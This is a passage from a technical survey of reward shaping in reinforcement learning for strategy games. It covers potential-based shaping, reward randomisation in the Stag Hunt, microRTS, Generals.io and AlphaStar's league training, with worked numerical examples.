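The step into each state between the first and the last adds that state's potential, and the step out subtracts it with the same weight, so the two terms cancel. If the final state's potential is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent cannot influence the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

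A three-step episode at γ = 0.9 shows the cancellation. The potential starts at 0, rises to 1 and then 3, and returns to 0 when the game ends.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Discounted extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −3.0 | −2.43 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

If the designer left the final potential at 3, the last extra reward would be −0.3 and the total would be 2.19. The agent could then raise its return by ending games in states with a high potential, whether or not it won them. In the strategy game above, a potential of 0.1 per enemy unit destroyed adds 1.2 to the return from the early attack during the game. A final potential of zero subtracts that 1.2 at the last step, so the attack is worth −0.4 again. Without this subtraction, the potential would have the same effect as the original bonus.

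*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in a game that never ends, the potential has to be bounded so that γ^TΦ(*s*_T) shrinks to nothing as *T* grows. It also notes that when an agent goes round in a circle, single steps can earn extra reward, but no policy can raise its total by repeating them. This corrects a common claim that going round in a circle earns no extra reward.

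Only extra rewards derived from a potential are safe in every game. With other extra rewards, an agent can collect different amounts on two routes between the same states. Suppose that a detour gives a bonus of 1 and the direct route gives none, while the original game gives a reward of 0.5 for going directly. The direct route is better in the original game, but the bonus makes the detour better. The proof that a potential is necessary constructs a game like this for any extra reward that does not come from one.

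Potential-based shaping can also substitute for a long horizon. If each state's potential equals the best return available from it, an action's immediate shaped reward averages zero when the action is optimal and less when it isn't. An agent that looked only one step ahead would then play perfectly. Designers rarely know these values, since finding them amounts to solving the game, but a rough estimate can still speed up learning.

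The method also preserves the effects of discounting. If γ makes a quick win worth more than a slower but more likely one, rushing remains the best policy under any potential function.

### Several players and several equilibria

The argument extends to games with several learners. If the opponents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the return of all a player's policies equally, so the player's best responses don't change. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others', so the set of Nash equilibria doesn't change either.

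Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of this in 2011. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved it independently in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) and added the converse, that any other form of extra reward changes the equilibria of some game. Each player may have its own potential. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the equilibria stay the same even if only some of the players receive shaping rewards.

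The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents learn. This matters in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare. In one set of payoffs from *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), the hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt the hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting the hare gets 3 and the other gets −10. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting the hare.

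An untrained partner chooses each animal half the time. Hunting the stag is then worth −3 on average and hunting the hare is worth 2, so the agents shift towards hunting the hare. Hunting the stag is better only when the partner also hunts it with a probability above 11/12, or about 92%.

Suppose that the hunters first have to walk to one of the animals, and that the designer assigns a potential of 1 to the stag's location. Agents that start with no expectations receive an immediate reward for walking there. They lose this reward later, but by then both hunters may have met at the stag and discovered the payoff of 4. A potential at the hare's burrow would have the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues cite a result by Wiewiora that explains this. For Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates. In a game with several equilibria, those initial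 estimates can determine which one the agents reach.

### Randomising the rewards

Tang and colleagues made deliberate use of the link between rewards and the equilibrium that agents find. They first proved a limit on how often ordinary training finds the stag. Let *a* be the payoff for a shared stag, *b* for a hare caught while the partner hunts the stag, *c* for hunting the stag alone and *d* for two hares. Define ε as (*a*−*b*)/(*d*−*c*). If ε is below 1 and both agents start with random probabilities, policy gradient learning, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher return, reaches the stag equilibrium with a probability of at most

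$$\frac{2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}$$

With *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, the limit is 27% when a lone stag hunter gets −5, 16% at −10 and 2% at −100. The benefit of hunting the stag together is the same in all three cases, so the larger penalty for hunting it alone is enough to deter learners. In experiments with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

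The remedy is to train several pairs of agents, each under randomly drawn payoffs, then test every pair in the original game and keep the best one. If necessary, that pair continues training under the original payoffs. Some draws make the stag attractive even with an unreliable partner, and agents that learned to hunt it can keep doing so after the payoffs return to normal. With *N* draws, the probability that at least one pair finds the stag equilibrium is at least 1−0.6^N, which is 92% for five draws and 99.4% for ten.

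A simpler change is to give each hunter the sum of both payoffs. In the example with −10, hunting the stag is then the better choice if the partner hunts it with a probability above 37.5%, so agents that start at 50% learn to hunt it more often. Tang and colleagues found that such sharing was not enough in their larger games.

Tang and colleagues used two grid games and Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by swallowing food and smaller players. In these games, they kept the list of events that earn reward and randomised only the size of each reward. Ordinary policy gradient training settled on safe, uncooperative play in all three games, even with added exploration methods. Randomised rewards led to a range of strategies, including risky cooperation with much higher payoffs for every player. A new agent trained against these strategies learned to cooperate or compete depending on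 its opponent's behaviour.

As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' failure to cooperate didn't mean that no better equilibrium existed. Searching for one requires training many extra agents, and somebody has to choose which events the random rewards may cover.

### Sparse and shaped reward in microRTS

Huang and Ontañón compared the strategies that agents learn from sparse and from shaped reward. They used microRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which workers harvest resources and construct buildings, and a barracks produces combat units. A player can also send its workers to attack immediately, which is called a worker rush.

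In the hardest task, the agent had to defeat an opponent that acted mostly at random. The sparse reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward was as follows.

| Event | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Winning | 5 |
| Producing a combat unit | 7 |
| Producing a worker | 1 |
| Harvesting a resource, and again for returning it to base | 1 |
| Each valid attack action | 1 |
| Constructing a building | 0.2 |
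| Moving the nearest unit closer to the enemy base, per unit of distance | 0.2 |

A single combat unit earned more reward than victory, and the agent's own losses carried no penalty. Some agents trained on this reward learned a worker rush, while others concentrated on harvesting and production. Huang and Ontañón suggest that such different strategies earned similar rewards. One agent that concentrated on harvesting and production had built up its economy and army but had not won after 6,000 ticks of the game's clock.

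Agents trained on the sparse reward alone hardly learned anything. Huang and Ontañón addressed this with a method they call action guidance, in which two agents learn from the same games. An auxiliary agent learned from the shaped reward and at first chose 95% of the actions. The main agent learned only from the match result and gradually took over choosing the actions.

| Training | Average result over 10 runs (−1 to 1) | Typical strategy |
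|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | −0.07 | Little learned |
| Shaped reward | 0.08 | Worker rush in some runs, economy and production in others |
| Action guidance, best version | 0.52 | Almost always a worker rush |

In microRTS, the rewards for events made early aggression less common. Most of the reward came from production, and winning early would have stopped the agent from collecting more of it. The bonus in the invented example favoured attack because attacking was the quickest way to earn it.

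Huang and Ontañón describe the guided agents as learning to win as fast as possible, although the agents learned only from the match result. That result is the same however long a win takes, but discounting makes earlier wins worth more. With γ = 0.99 and ten ticks per decision, a win after 440 ticks keeps 64% of its weight, while one after 6,000 ticks keeps 0.2%. Rushing may also have been the easiest way to beat an opponent that could not organise a defence. Huang and Ontañón didn't vary γ or test the agents against an opponent that punishes rushes, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

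In another task, the agents had to produce combat units. The shaped reward was 7 for each unit, 1 for harvesting a resource and 1 for returning it. Agents trained on this reward harvested everything first and produced units only after the resources ran out, probably because the small rewards were easier to find. With a short period of guidance, the main agent learned to harvest and produce at the same time. In a typical game, it had three combat units after 890 ticks, while the agent trained on the shaped reward had three after 1,410.

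Both kinds of agent ended with about the same number of units, so the total score did not show a difference that would matter against a rival. Huang and Ontañón point out that a player that delays production has no army if the enemy attacks early. After a longer period of guidance, the main agent had the same habit as its guide. After a short period, however, it failed at the harder task of winning the game, with an average result of −0.05. More guidance gives a beginner more help but also passes on more of the guide's bias.

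### Chasing, guarding and standing still

*Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) varies the rewards of a defender in a game of capture the flag between two simulated boats. The attacker tries to take the flag from the defender's base and carry it home. The defender gets 2 points for tagging the attacker before it reaches the flag and 1 for tagging it afterwards. It loses 1 point when the attacker takes the flag, and 2 when the attacker gets home with it or when the defender leaves the field.

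The experimenters trained defenders against two programmed attackers, an easy one that followed a fixed path and a hard one that dodged. They added rewards for approaching the attacker, penalties for approaching the edge of the field, or both. The paper introduces its method as potential-based shaping, but its rewards depend on the boat's current distance, not on the change in a potential, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't cover them.

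Both additions made learning faster. The final score stayed about the same against the easy attacker but fell by about 20% against the hard one. Doubling the strength of the added rewards removed this drop and shortened training from 550,000 to 400,000 steps.

The rewards also changed how the defender played. Penalties near the edge kept it in a smaller area, which was effective against an attacker that always came through the middle but left gaps for one that dodged. Rewards for approaching made it chase more aggressively, which worked better against the hard attacker. With both, the defender often went out of bounds while chasing and scored worse than with either alone.

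A third reward, for saving energy, was largest when the defender stood still. It cut the score against the hard attacker by 50–60%. The defender learned to wait beside its flag, let the attacker take it and tag the attacker on the way out. Under the game's rules, this earns −1 and then +1, for a total of 0, whereas an early tag earns 2. The reward for standing still made up the difference.

### Penalties for inequality

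Some designers add rewards specifically to make agents less selfish. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, subtracted a penalty when agents' rewards were unequal. Agent *i* learned from

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

where *r*_i is its ordinary reward, *N* is the number of agents and *e*_j is a running total of agent *j*'s recent rewards, in which older rewards fade. The α term penalises having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came at α = 5 and β = 0.05.

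The experiments used groups of five agents in two games. Harvest is a version of the commons game described earlier. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that fines another agent. Agents without the penalties described above failed to cooperate in either game.

Guilt helped most in Cleanup. Agents with the β penalty cleaned more and the group collected more apples, provided enough agents had the penalty. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while envy helped much more, even when just one agent in five had it.

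The envy term, α, protects the apples by rewarding attacks on whoever harvests the most. Suppose that one agent's recent total is 10 and the other four have 4 each. At the best settings, each of the four loses 7.5 per step to envy, while the leader loses 0.3 to guilt. Every point that an attack takes from the leader's total reduces each envious agent's penalty by 1.25. Envy can therefore reduce overharvesting without reducing the number of attacks, and it would still give agents a reason to attack the leader in a game where taking the lead is harmless.

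The penalties also shorten the delay between an action and its consequences. Overharvesting brings reward immediately and empties the orchard much later, but the inequality appears as soon as one agent gets ahead. Hughes and colleagues call this an early warning system. When they delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared, which supports their explanation. The method requires each agent to see every other agent's recent rewards, which rivals would seldom reveal.

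### Learning a reward from social outcomes

With inequality penalties, someone still has to decide by hand how much to penalize each step. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to predict which actions lead to good outcomes for the group. They scored whole episodes of Harvest on the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the episode they were still finding apples, and peace. An agent hit by the beam was temporarily removed from the game, and peace was the share of the agents' time spent in play.

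The network assigns a reward to each observation and action. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums of its rewards over two episodes, it predicts that the first has the better score with probability

$$P=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

Sums of 12 and 10, for example, give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the actual scores. The agents then learn from the predicted rewards instead of from the apples they eat. Because these rewards spread a judgement about the whole episode over individual steps, even agents with a fairly short horizon can respond to it.

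Agents trained with PPO on the ordinary apple reward stripped the orchard and never recovered, even with longer training. With predicted rewards, they learned to harvest sustainably. One version of the network gave a lower reward for eating an apple with no others nearby, though nobody had programmed this rule. Another version did not learn the distinction clearly, but its agents did about as well.

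When the score combined total harvest with peace, peace increased and the harvest did not fall. Combining harvest with equality or sustainability worked the same way, though the runs that included equality collapsed more deeply before recovering. Caftory and colleagues present these changes as curves averaged over five runs in a single game and call the method a proof of concept. Gallego also found that peace did not reduce the harvest in Gathering.

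Caftory and colleagues note that scoring whole episodes makes it hard to identify short or rare actions with a large effect. This limitation matters particularly for early aggression, because a single attack in the opening can decide the rest of the game.

### When restraint becomes passivity

A reward that discourages fighting can also stop agents from playing to win. In *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford University student project and therefore minor evidence, Wang and Soatto trained two sides of a 20-turn wargame by self-play. Under the game's own scoring, agents improved steadily over about 50 generations. When the students increased the penalty for losses or added one for actions, both sides often avoided damaging engagements and let the time run out. These agents never became competent enough for a fair comparison of strategies, so their passivity may be partly due to failed training.

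The students suggest that the game already rewarded caution and that the penalties rewarded it again. In the invented strategy game, a penalty for lost units corrected a bonus that had made a losing attack attractive. Without that bonus, the same penalty of 0.1 per unit would lower the value of the build-up from 0.3 to zero. A player that could hold out for a draw without losing any units would then have no reason to fight.

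## Why self-play learns early attacks first, and what changes that

If reward comes only from the final result and is not discounted, a quick win is worth no more than a slow one. An agent may still learn early attacks first, because some strategies are easier to learn than others and because its opponents are learning too.

### Why attacking can be easier to learn

Short games give an agent more results to learn from. A million steps of play contain about 6,700 games of 150 steps but 1,300 games of 750 steps. Suppose a small change in play raises the win rate by two percentage points. Over 6,700 games, that gain is more than three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), but over 1,300 games it is about one and a half times. In the longer games, the agent also has to learn about five times as many decisions from each result. An agent may therefore improve a rush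 faster than a build-up, even if the build-up would eventually be better.

Early in self-play, the opponent cannot defend itself, so even a clumsy attack succeeds and a stronger economy adds little. Huang and Ontañón's guided agents learned their worker rush against this kind of opponent.

Building an economy also requires several skills to work together. Suppose an attack takes two skills and a build-up takes five, and a beginner manages each skill half the time. The attack then works in 25% of games and the build-up in 3%. If practice raises one skill from 50% to 60%, the attack's success rate rises by five percentage points, eight times the build-up's gain of 0.6.

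DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*, about a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, gives a similar explanation. Some strategies are easier to get better at, so simple reinforcement learning concentrates on them. The agent practices the others less, and they look less and less effective until it abandons them.

These explanations are plausible but largely untested. Agents play more games per million steps when games are shorter, but that does not show that the extra games make them rush. A direct test could train agents on equal numbers of games instead of equal numbers of steps, or give them a competent defender to play against from the start. Attacking is also not the easier skill in every game. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues thought it was harder than collecting apples peacefully.

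### A cycle of rush, defence and growth

The value of a rush also depends on what opponents do. In an invented game, each player chooses between a rush, a defensive opening and greedy growth, which builds an economy without protecting it. The table shows the average result for the strategy in each row. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so 0.6 means winning 80% of games.

| | Against a rush | Against defence | Against greedy growth |
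|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Defence | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Greedy growth | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

No single strategy is best. In equilibrium, players mix the three so that none of them does better than the others. If *r*, *d* and *g* are the probabilities of a rush, defence and growth, this requires

$$0.6g-0.4d=0,\qquad 0.4r-0.2g=0,\qquad 0.2d-0.6r=0$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is *r* = 1/6, *d* = 1/2 and *g* = 1/3. Good players therefore rush in one game in six, although nothing in the game rewards speed.

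| Policy | Best reply | Average loss to that reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always rush | Defence | 0.4 |
| Always defend | Greedy growth | 0.2 |
| Always grow | Rush | 0.6 |
| Half defence, half growth | Rush or greedy growth | 0.1 |
| Equilibrium mix | Any | 0 |

A player who never rushes loses at least 0.1 per game on average to an opponent who knows this, because the opponent can safely grow greedily. So an agent that gives up early attacks completely has probably gone too far.

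Self-play does not automatically find this mix. If the first agent grows greedily, without defending, and each new agent learns the best reply to the latest one, the second agent rushes, the third defends, and the fourth grows greedily again, which brings back the rush. Training against all past versions slows this cycle. Rushing is better than defending only while more than a third of opponents grow greedily, and growing greedily is better than defending only while fewer than a sixth of opponents rush.

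A lack of skill can also stop the cycle at the rush. Suppose a beginner defends so badly that its defence loses to a rush by 0.3 instead of winning by 0.4. A rush then beats both alternatives, so it is the best strategy the agent can play. Against a rushing copy of itself, the agent gets 0 on average by rushing and −0.3 by defending. It therefore defends less, and its defence doesn't improve. To escape, it has to practise defending until defence is worthwhile. Human examples, shaping rewards, a wider range of opponents or more exploration might provide that practice.

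### Aggressive self-play in Generals.io

Two papers on the online strategy game Generals.io got different results with win/loss reward. In the one-on-one version, each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other's. Players see only the cells on or next to their own territory, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each side has. A turn lasts half a second. Ordinary land produces one unit per cell every 50 turns, and a general produces one every two turns.

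The map also has neutral castles. Capturing one uses up 40 to 50 units. The castle then produces one unit every two turns, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to replace them. Until then, the player who captured it has a smaller army than an opponent who saved those units for an attack.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate human moves in 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player. This network could beat mediocre players but was easy to exploit. They then trained it further by self-play, using PPO and a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent soon adopted what they call an "overly aggressive, exploitable strategy", spending most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off.

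This agent started by imitating fairly strong players, so its early opponents were not helpless, and untrained opponents cannot fully explain its aggression. Discounting cannot be ruled out as a contributing cause, because the paper's description of self-play training does not give the value of γ.

To correct the problem, Straka and Schmid added potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Their potential function was

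$$\Phi = 0.4\,C + 0.3\,(L + A)$$

where *C*, *L* and *A* compare the agent's castles, land and army with the enemy's. For land, the comparison is

$$L=\frac{\log(\text{own land}/\text{enemy land})}{\log M}$$

and the other two terms work in the same way. The constant *M* is the largest ratio that counts, which keeps each term between −1 and 1. Equal amounts give 0. If *M* were 2, an agent with 1.41 times as much land as the enemy would get 0.5 for land, which adds 0.15 to the potential.

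With reward shaping, the agent focused on gaining a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. In the last stage, Straka and Schmid trained each new agent against a pool of its three most recent predecessors. When the new agent won 45% of games against the pool, it replaced the oldest agent in it.

The table shows the percentage of games that the agent in each row won against the agent in each column. Each pair played 2,000 games.

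| | Imitation | Self-play | Shaping | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 31.2% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Self-play added | 68.8% | – | 28.1% | 21.6% |
| Shaping added | 73.6% | 71.9% | – | 29.8% |
| Population added | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% | – |

Against the imitation agent, the aggressive agent did nearly as well as the agent with shaping, but the agent with shaping won 71.9% of the games between them. Similarly, training against a population did not raise the win rate against the imitation agent, but the resulting agent won 70.2% of games against its predecessor. A weak test opponent can therefore hide the drawbacks of too much aggression. The comparison used one agent of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

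### The same reward without shaping

A year later, the same two researchers and Viliam Lisý trained a much stronger agent on wins and losses alone (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*). It started from random play, used γ = 1 and always trained against its current version. During a two-month test on the public one-on-one ladder, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the best agent from 2025, and lost the other because of a connection failure.

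Training on wins and losses alone therefore doesn't always end in an exploitable rush. But the two projects differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

| | 2025 project | 2026 project |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Imitation of human games | Random |
| Training opponents | Recent versions of the agent | Current copy only |
| Distance between generals | At least 15 steps | 2–6 steps at first, later 17–28 |
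| Network | Convolutional | Transformer |
| Training of the best agent | 36 hours on one GPU | 7 days on four GPUs |

The projects also used different values of λ, which affects how the algorithm assigns credit to earlier actions. They probably differed even more in the amount of training experience than in computing time. The 2026 agent trained on about 40 billion frames (a frame is one turn of one game). If the 2025 agent trained at its simulator's reported speed of about 3,500 frames per second, it saw roughly 450 million frames in 36 hours, about a hundredth as many.

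The starting distance between the generals matters especially for early attacks. On a full-size map, a player that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general, so it gets hardly any wins or losses to learn from. Training therefore began with the generals 2–6 steps apart, then widened the range to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. The agent advanced to the next range once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent.

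This curriculum practically taught the agent to attack first. When the enemy general is only a few steps away, there is little time or reason to build an economy. As the distance grows, the defender has more time to prepare for an attack. The final agent's success suggests that learning to rush first does little lasting harm if later training makes other strategies worthwhile. It also shows that frequent results help a beginner start learning, but it doesn't show that they cause agents to rush.

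The 2026 agent played its public games using an average of its network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. The 2026 paper suggests that this averaged version keeps some ability to beat opponents that the latest version no longer meets, so it might provide some of the benefit of a population of past opponents. From 4,000 iterations onwards, the averaged version beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. But the researchers did not establish why it was better.

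Neither paper measures when agents attacked. The 2026 agent's games against itself lasted about 730 turns on average, but this doesn't show when attacks began, since equally matched players could fight from early on and still need that long to finish. In one game illustrated in the 2026 paper, the players had met by turn 44, and the agent saw the enemy general much later, by turn 233. The researchers released replays of all rated games from the two-month test, so others could measure the timing directly.

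### How long the advantage of shaping lasted

The 2026 paper also tested shaping in a controlled experiment. It trained four agents with shaping and four without, using a smaller network and smaller maps than for the final agent. Each pair shared a random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, and all eight agents used the same starting-distance curriculum. With *a* and *a′* for the two players' armies and *l* and *l′* for their land, the potential was

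$$\Phi=0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right)+0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right)$$

where "clip" limits each term to between −1 and 1. The potential was zero at the end of the game, as the shaping theorem requires.

| Training iterations | Average lead of the shaped agents (Elo) | Direct games won by the shaped agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 149 | 75% |
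| 10,000 | 93 | 65% |

For the first 1,500 iterations, the shaped agents were on average behind the agents trained on wins and losses alone. They then pulled ahead and led in every pair between 2,500 and 6,000 iterations. At 10,000 iterations, their average lead was 93 Elo, but they led by 219 and 152 in two pairs, while the agents trained on wins and losses alone had caught up in the other two, where the leads were 2 and −1.

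The researchers expect the advantage to shrink further with more training. The final agent trained on about 15 times as many frames as each agent in this experiment. Their guess is reasonable, but four pairs are too few to show that the advantage would disappear.

The shaping in this experiment differs from the 2025 version because its potential has no term for castles. If both players have 200 units and one spends 45 on a castle, that player's army term falls by 0.16, so the shaping initially discourages the investment. In 2025, castles had the largest weight in the potential and an agent received immediate reward for capturing one. The older potential may therefore have done more to steer agents away from rushing.

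The ablation also doesn't show why the agents without shaping were weaker in the middle of training. They may have been stuck on a rush and escaped it at different times, which would explain why two caught up and two did not. But the paper reports only how strong the agents were, not how they played, and slower learning overall would produce the same ratings.

### AlphaStar and its league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind developed in 2018 and 2019, is the best-known case of agents that rushed early in training and later stopped. In StarCraft II, players gather resources and build bases and armies, but they can see only part of the map. AlphaStar first learned from human games and then trained in a league, a growing population of agents that played against each other.

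DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes how strategies changed during training. At first, the agents favoured very quick rushes with Photon Cannons, defensive buildings that a player can place in the enemy's base, or with Dark Templars, which are invisible fighters. As counter-strategies appeared, agents abandoned these risky attacks. Some built unusually large numbers of workers to strengthen their economy, while others sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the enemy's workers.

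This order fits the cycle, since a rush loses its advantage once opponents learn to defend. However, DeepMind gave no figures for how often the agents rushed or when they stopped. Its example of agents sacrificing Oracles shows that they still attacked the enemy's economy after they stopped trying to win with a rush.

The full technical account, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describes a later version of the system. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues rewarded wins and losses without discounting so that the objective would match the true goal of winning. Some agents also received rewards for following human strategies. If the January version also left out discounting, quick wins were worth no more than slow ones, so its early rushes must have had another cause.

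The later league had three types of agent.

| Type | Number | Training opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and past main agents it can no longer beat | Beat every opponent |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, and sometimes their earlier versions if the current ones are too strong | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
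| League exploiter | 6 | Past players from the whole league | Find strategies that no player in the league can beat |

A main agent chose past opponents mainly according to how hard they were to beat. If it beat an opponent with probability *x*, the chance of choosing that opponent was proportional to

$$(1-x)^p$$

where a larger *p* favours the hardest opponents more strongly. Suppose that *p* = 2 and that an agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. It then plays 1% of these games against the easiest, 28% against the middle one and 71% against the hardest. If the hardest opponent uses a rush, the agent gets a lot of practice at defending against it. A uniform choice would give that opponent only a third of the games.

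Exploiters keep up this pressure. A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it can specialise in a rush that a prepared opponent would easily stop. After saving a copy of the main exploiter, the league resets it to its starting policy and trains it to find a new weakness. In the invented game, such an agent would learn to rush whenever the main agent grew too greedily. The main agent can then stop using rushes without forgetting how to defend against them.

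Vinyals and colleagues tested this design in a smaller setting, with one map and one of the game's three factions.

| Training | Elo rating of the main agents |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 |
| League exploiters added | 1,824 |

In another comparison, agents trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 reached by agents that also played against past versions. But their lowest win rate against any of their own past versions was 46%, compared with 71% for the other agents. Self-play made them strong on average, but they forgot how to beat some older strategies.

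The full league contained many cycles in which agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 included an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. So the exploiters continued to beat each other in cycles, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies outside their training, including a cannon rush.

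These results support using exploiters, but they do not show that exploiters ended the rushing DeepMind described in January. Agents in the January league had individual goals, such as beating a particular competitor, and the later league was a different system. Neither account covers how the timing of attacks changed when exploiters joined.

Human data also mattered, since agents trained without it reached only 149 on the same rating scale. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that can already fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries air units, because it does not yet know how to use them. It would have to carry out thousands of steps competently before switching became worthwhile. Imitating human play gives an agent some of these strategies from the start, and a penalty for moving too far from human play helps keep them available.

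The Generals.io results show that human data does not always prevent aggression and is not always necessary. The 2025 agent was first trained on human games and still became too aggressive, but its later training did not penalize it for moving away from human play. The 2026 agent used no human data and became superhuman in a simpler game.

League training takes a lot of compute. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) write in *Minimax Exploiter* that exploiters have more trouble finding weaknesses as the main agents improve, which can slow the league down. They therefore give an exploiter extra reward during the game when the main agent's own estimates show that the main agent's position has worsened. In several games, including Atari Boxing, exploiters learned faster with this reward than with the final result alone.

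### Adapting to unfamiliar opponents

A learned opening can also change with the opponent. *STRATA* (2026) describes a strategy-game agent that records lessons from its matches and looks them up later. After it played against a rushing program, its lessons increasingly favoured steady production, defence and economic recovery. This matches the prediction from the invented game, although the agent learned from recorded lessons rather than from a discounted return.

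Even a league may leave an agent vulnerable to strategies it has not met. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained two systems in microRTS with the same amount of experience and the same kind of self-play league. One was an ordinary PPO agent, and the other had a "strategist" that chose general commands and a separate network that controlled the units.

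The strategist estimated which training opponents the enemy most resembled, based on the enemy buildings, units and workers it had observed. It then chose commands for the economy, the types of unit to build, the army's posture and the use of workers. Against the two strongest opponents that neither system had met in training, the system with a strategist won 97% and 34% of games, compared with 55% and 1% for the ordinary agent.

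Better timing of attacks probably doesn't explain this improvement. Leenders and colleagues changed individual commands and compared the resulting games with matching games without the change. A command to grow raised the average number of new workers from 0.91 to 2.23, and commands for particular types of unit completely changed the composition of new armies. But a command to attack had no detectable effect on the army's position, and a command to harass did not send more workers into the enemy's half.

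## Episode length, time limits and how games end

A build-up strategy needs a game long enough to recover the resources it uses. In Generals.io, a neutral castle takes 80 to 100 turns to replace the units spent capturing it. A player who captures a castle 60 turns before the game ends finishes with a smaller army than if they had left the castle alone.

### Payback time

The table compares the player's army after capturing a castle with the army it would have had without the capture. Capturing the castle uses up 45 units, and the castle then produces one unit every other turn.

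| Turns since the capture | Difference in army size |
|---|---|
| 0 | −45 |
| 17 | −36.5 |
| 60 | −15 |
| 90 | 0 |
| 200 | +55 |
| 500 | +205 |

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* calls the castle the game's clearest example of a longer-horizon investment, which a player has to make when the opponent cannot exploit the temporary loss of units. The generals start at least 17 steps apart. If the opponent's army sets out when the castle is captured, it arrives while the player is still down more than 36 units from the capture. Games between two copies of the agent last about 730 turns on average, so a player who captures a castle early usually has plenty of time to regain the units spent on it, provided they survive the first 90 turns.

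Timing also matters for smaller investments, such as taking ordinary land. All ordinary land cells produce units at the same time, so a player who takes a cell one turn before production gets a unit almost immediately, while a player who takes it a turn later waits nearly 50 turns.

Agents don't always find an investment that would pay off in time. *StarCraft II* (2017), an early test of reinforcement learning in that game, included a task that rewarded agents for the resources they collected within a fixed time. Only one agent, the best of those with one type of neural network, learned to raise its income by producing more workers. It averaged 3,978, compared with about 3,350 for the best agents with the two other types and 7,566 for a professional-level human. The human's score suggests that much more investment would have paid off within the time limit, so the agents probably failed to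 discover its value.

### Shorter episodes and lower discount factors

A shorter episode removes late rewards, while a lower discount factor makes them count less. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every unit its castle produces, at half a unit per turn. The table shows the discounted value of that production. The castle is worth capturing if this value exceeds its cost of 45.

| Turns remaining | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.98 |
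|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| 200 | 100 | 43.3 | 24.6 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

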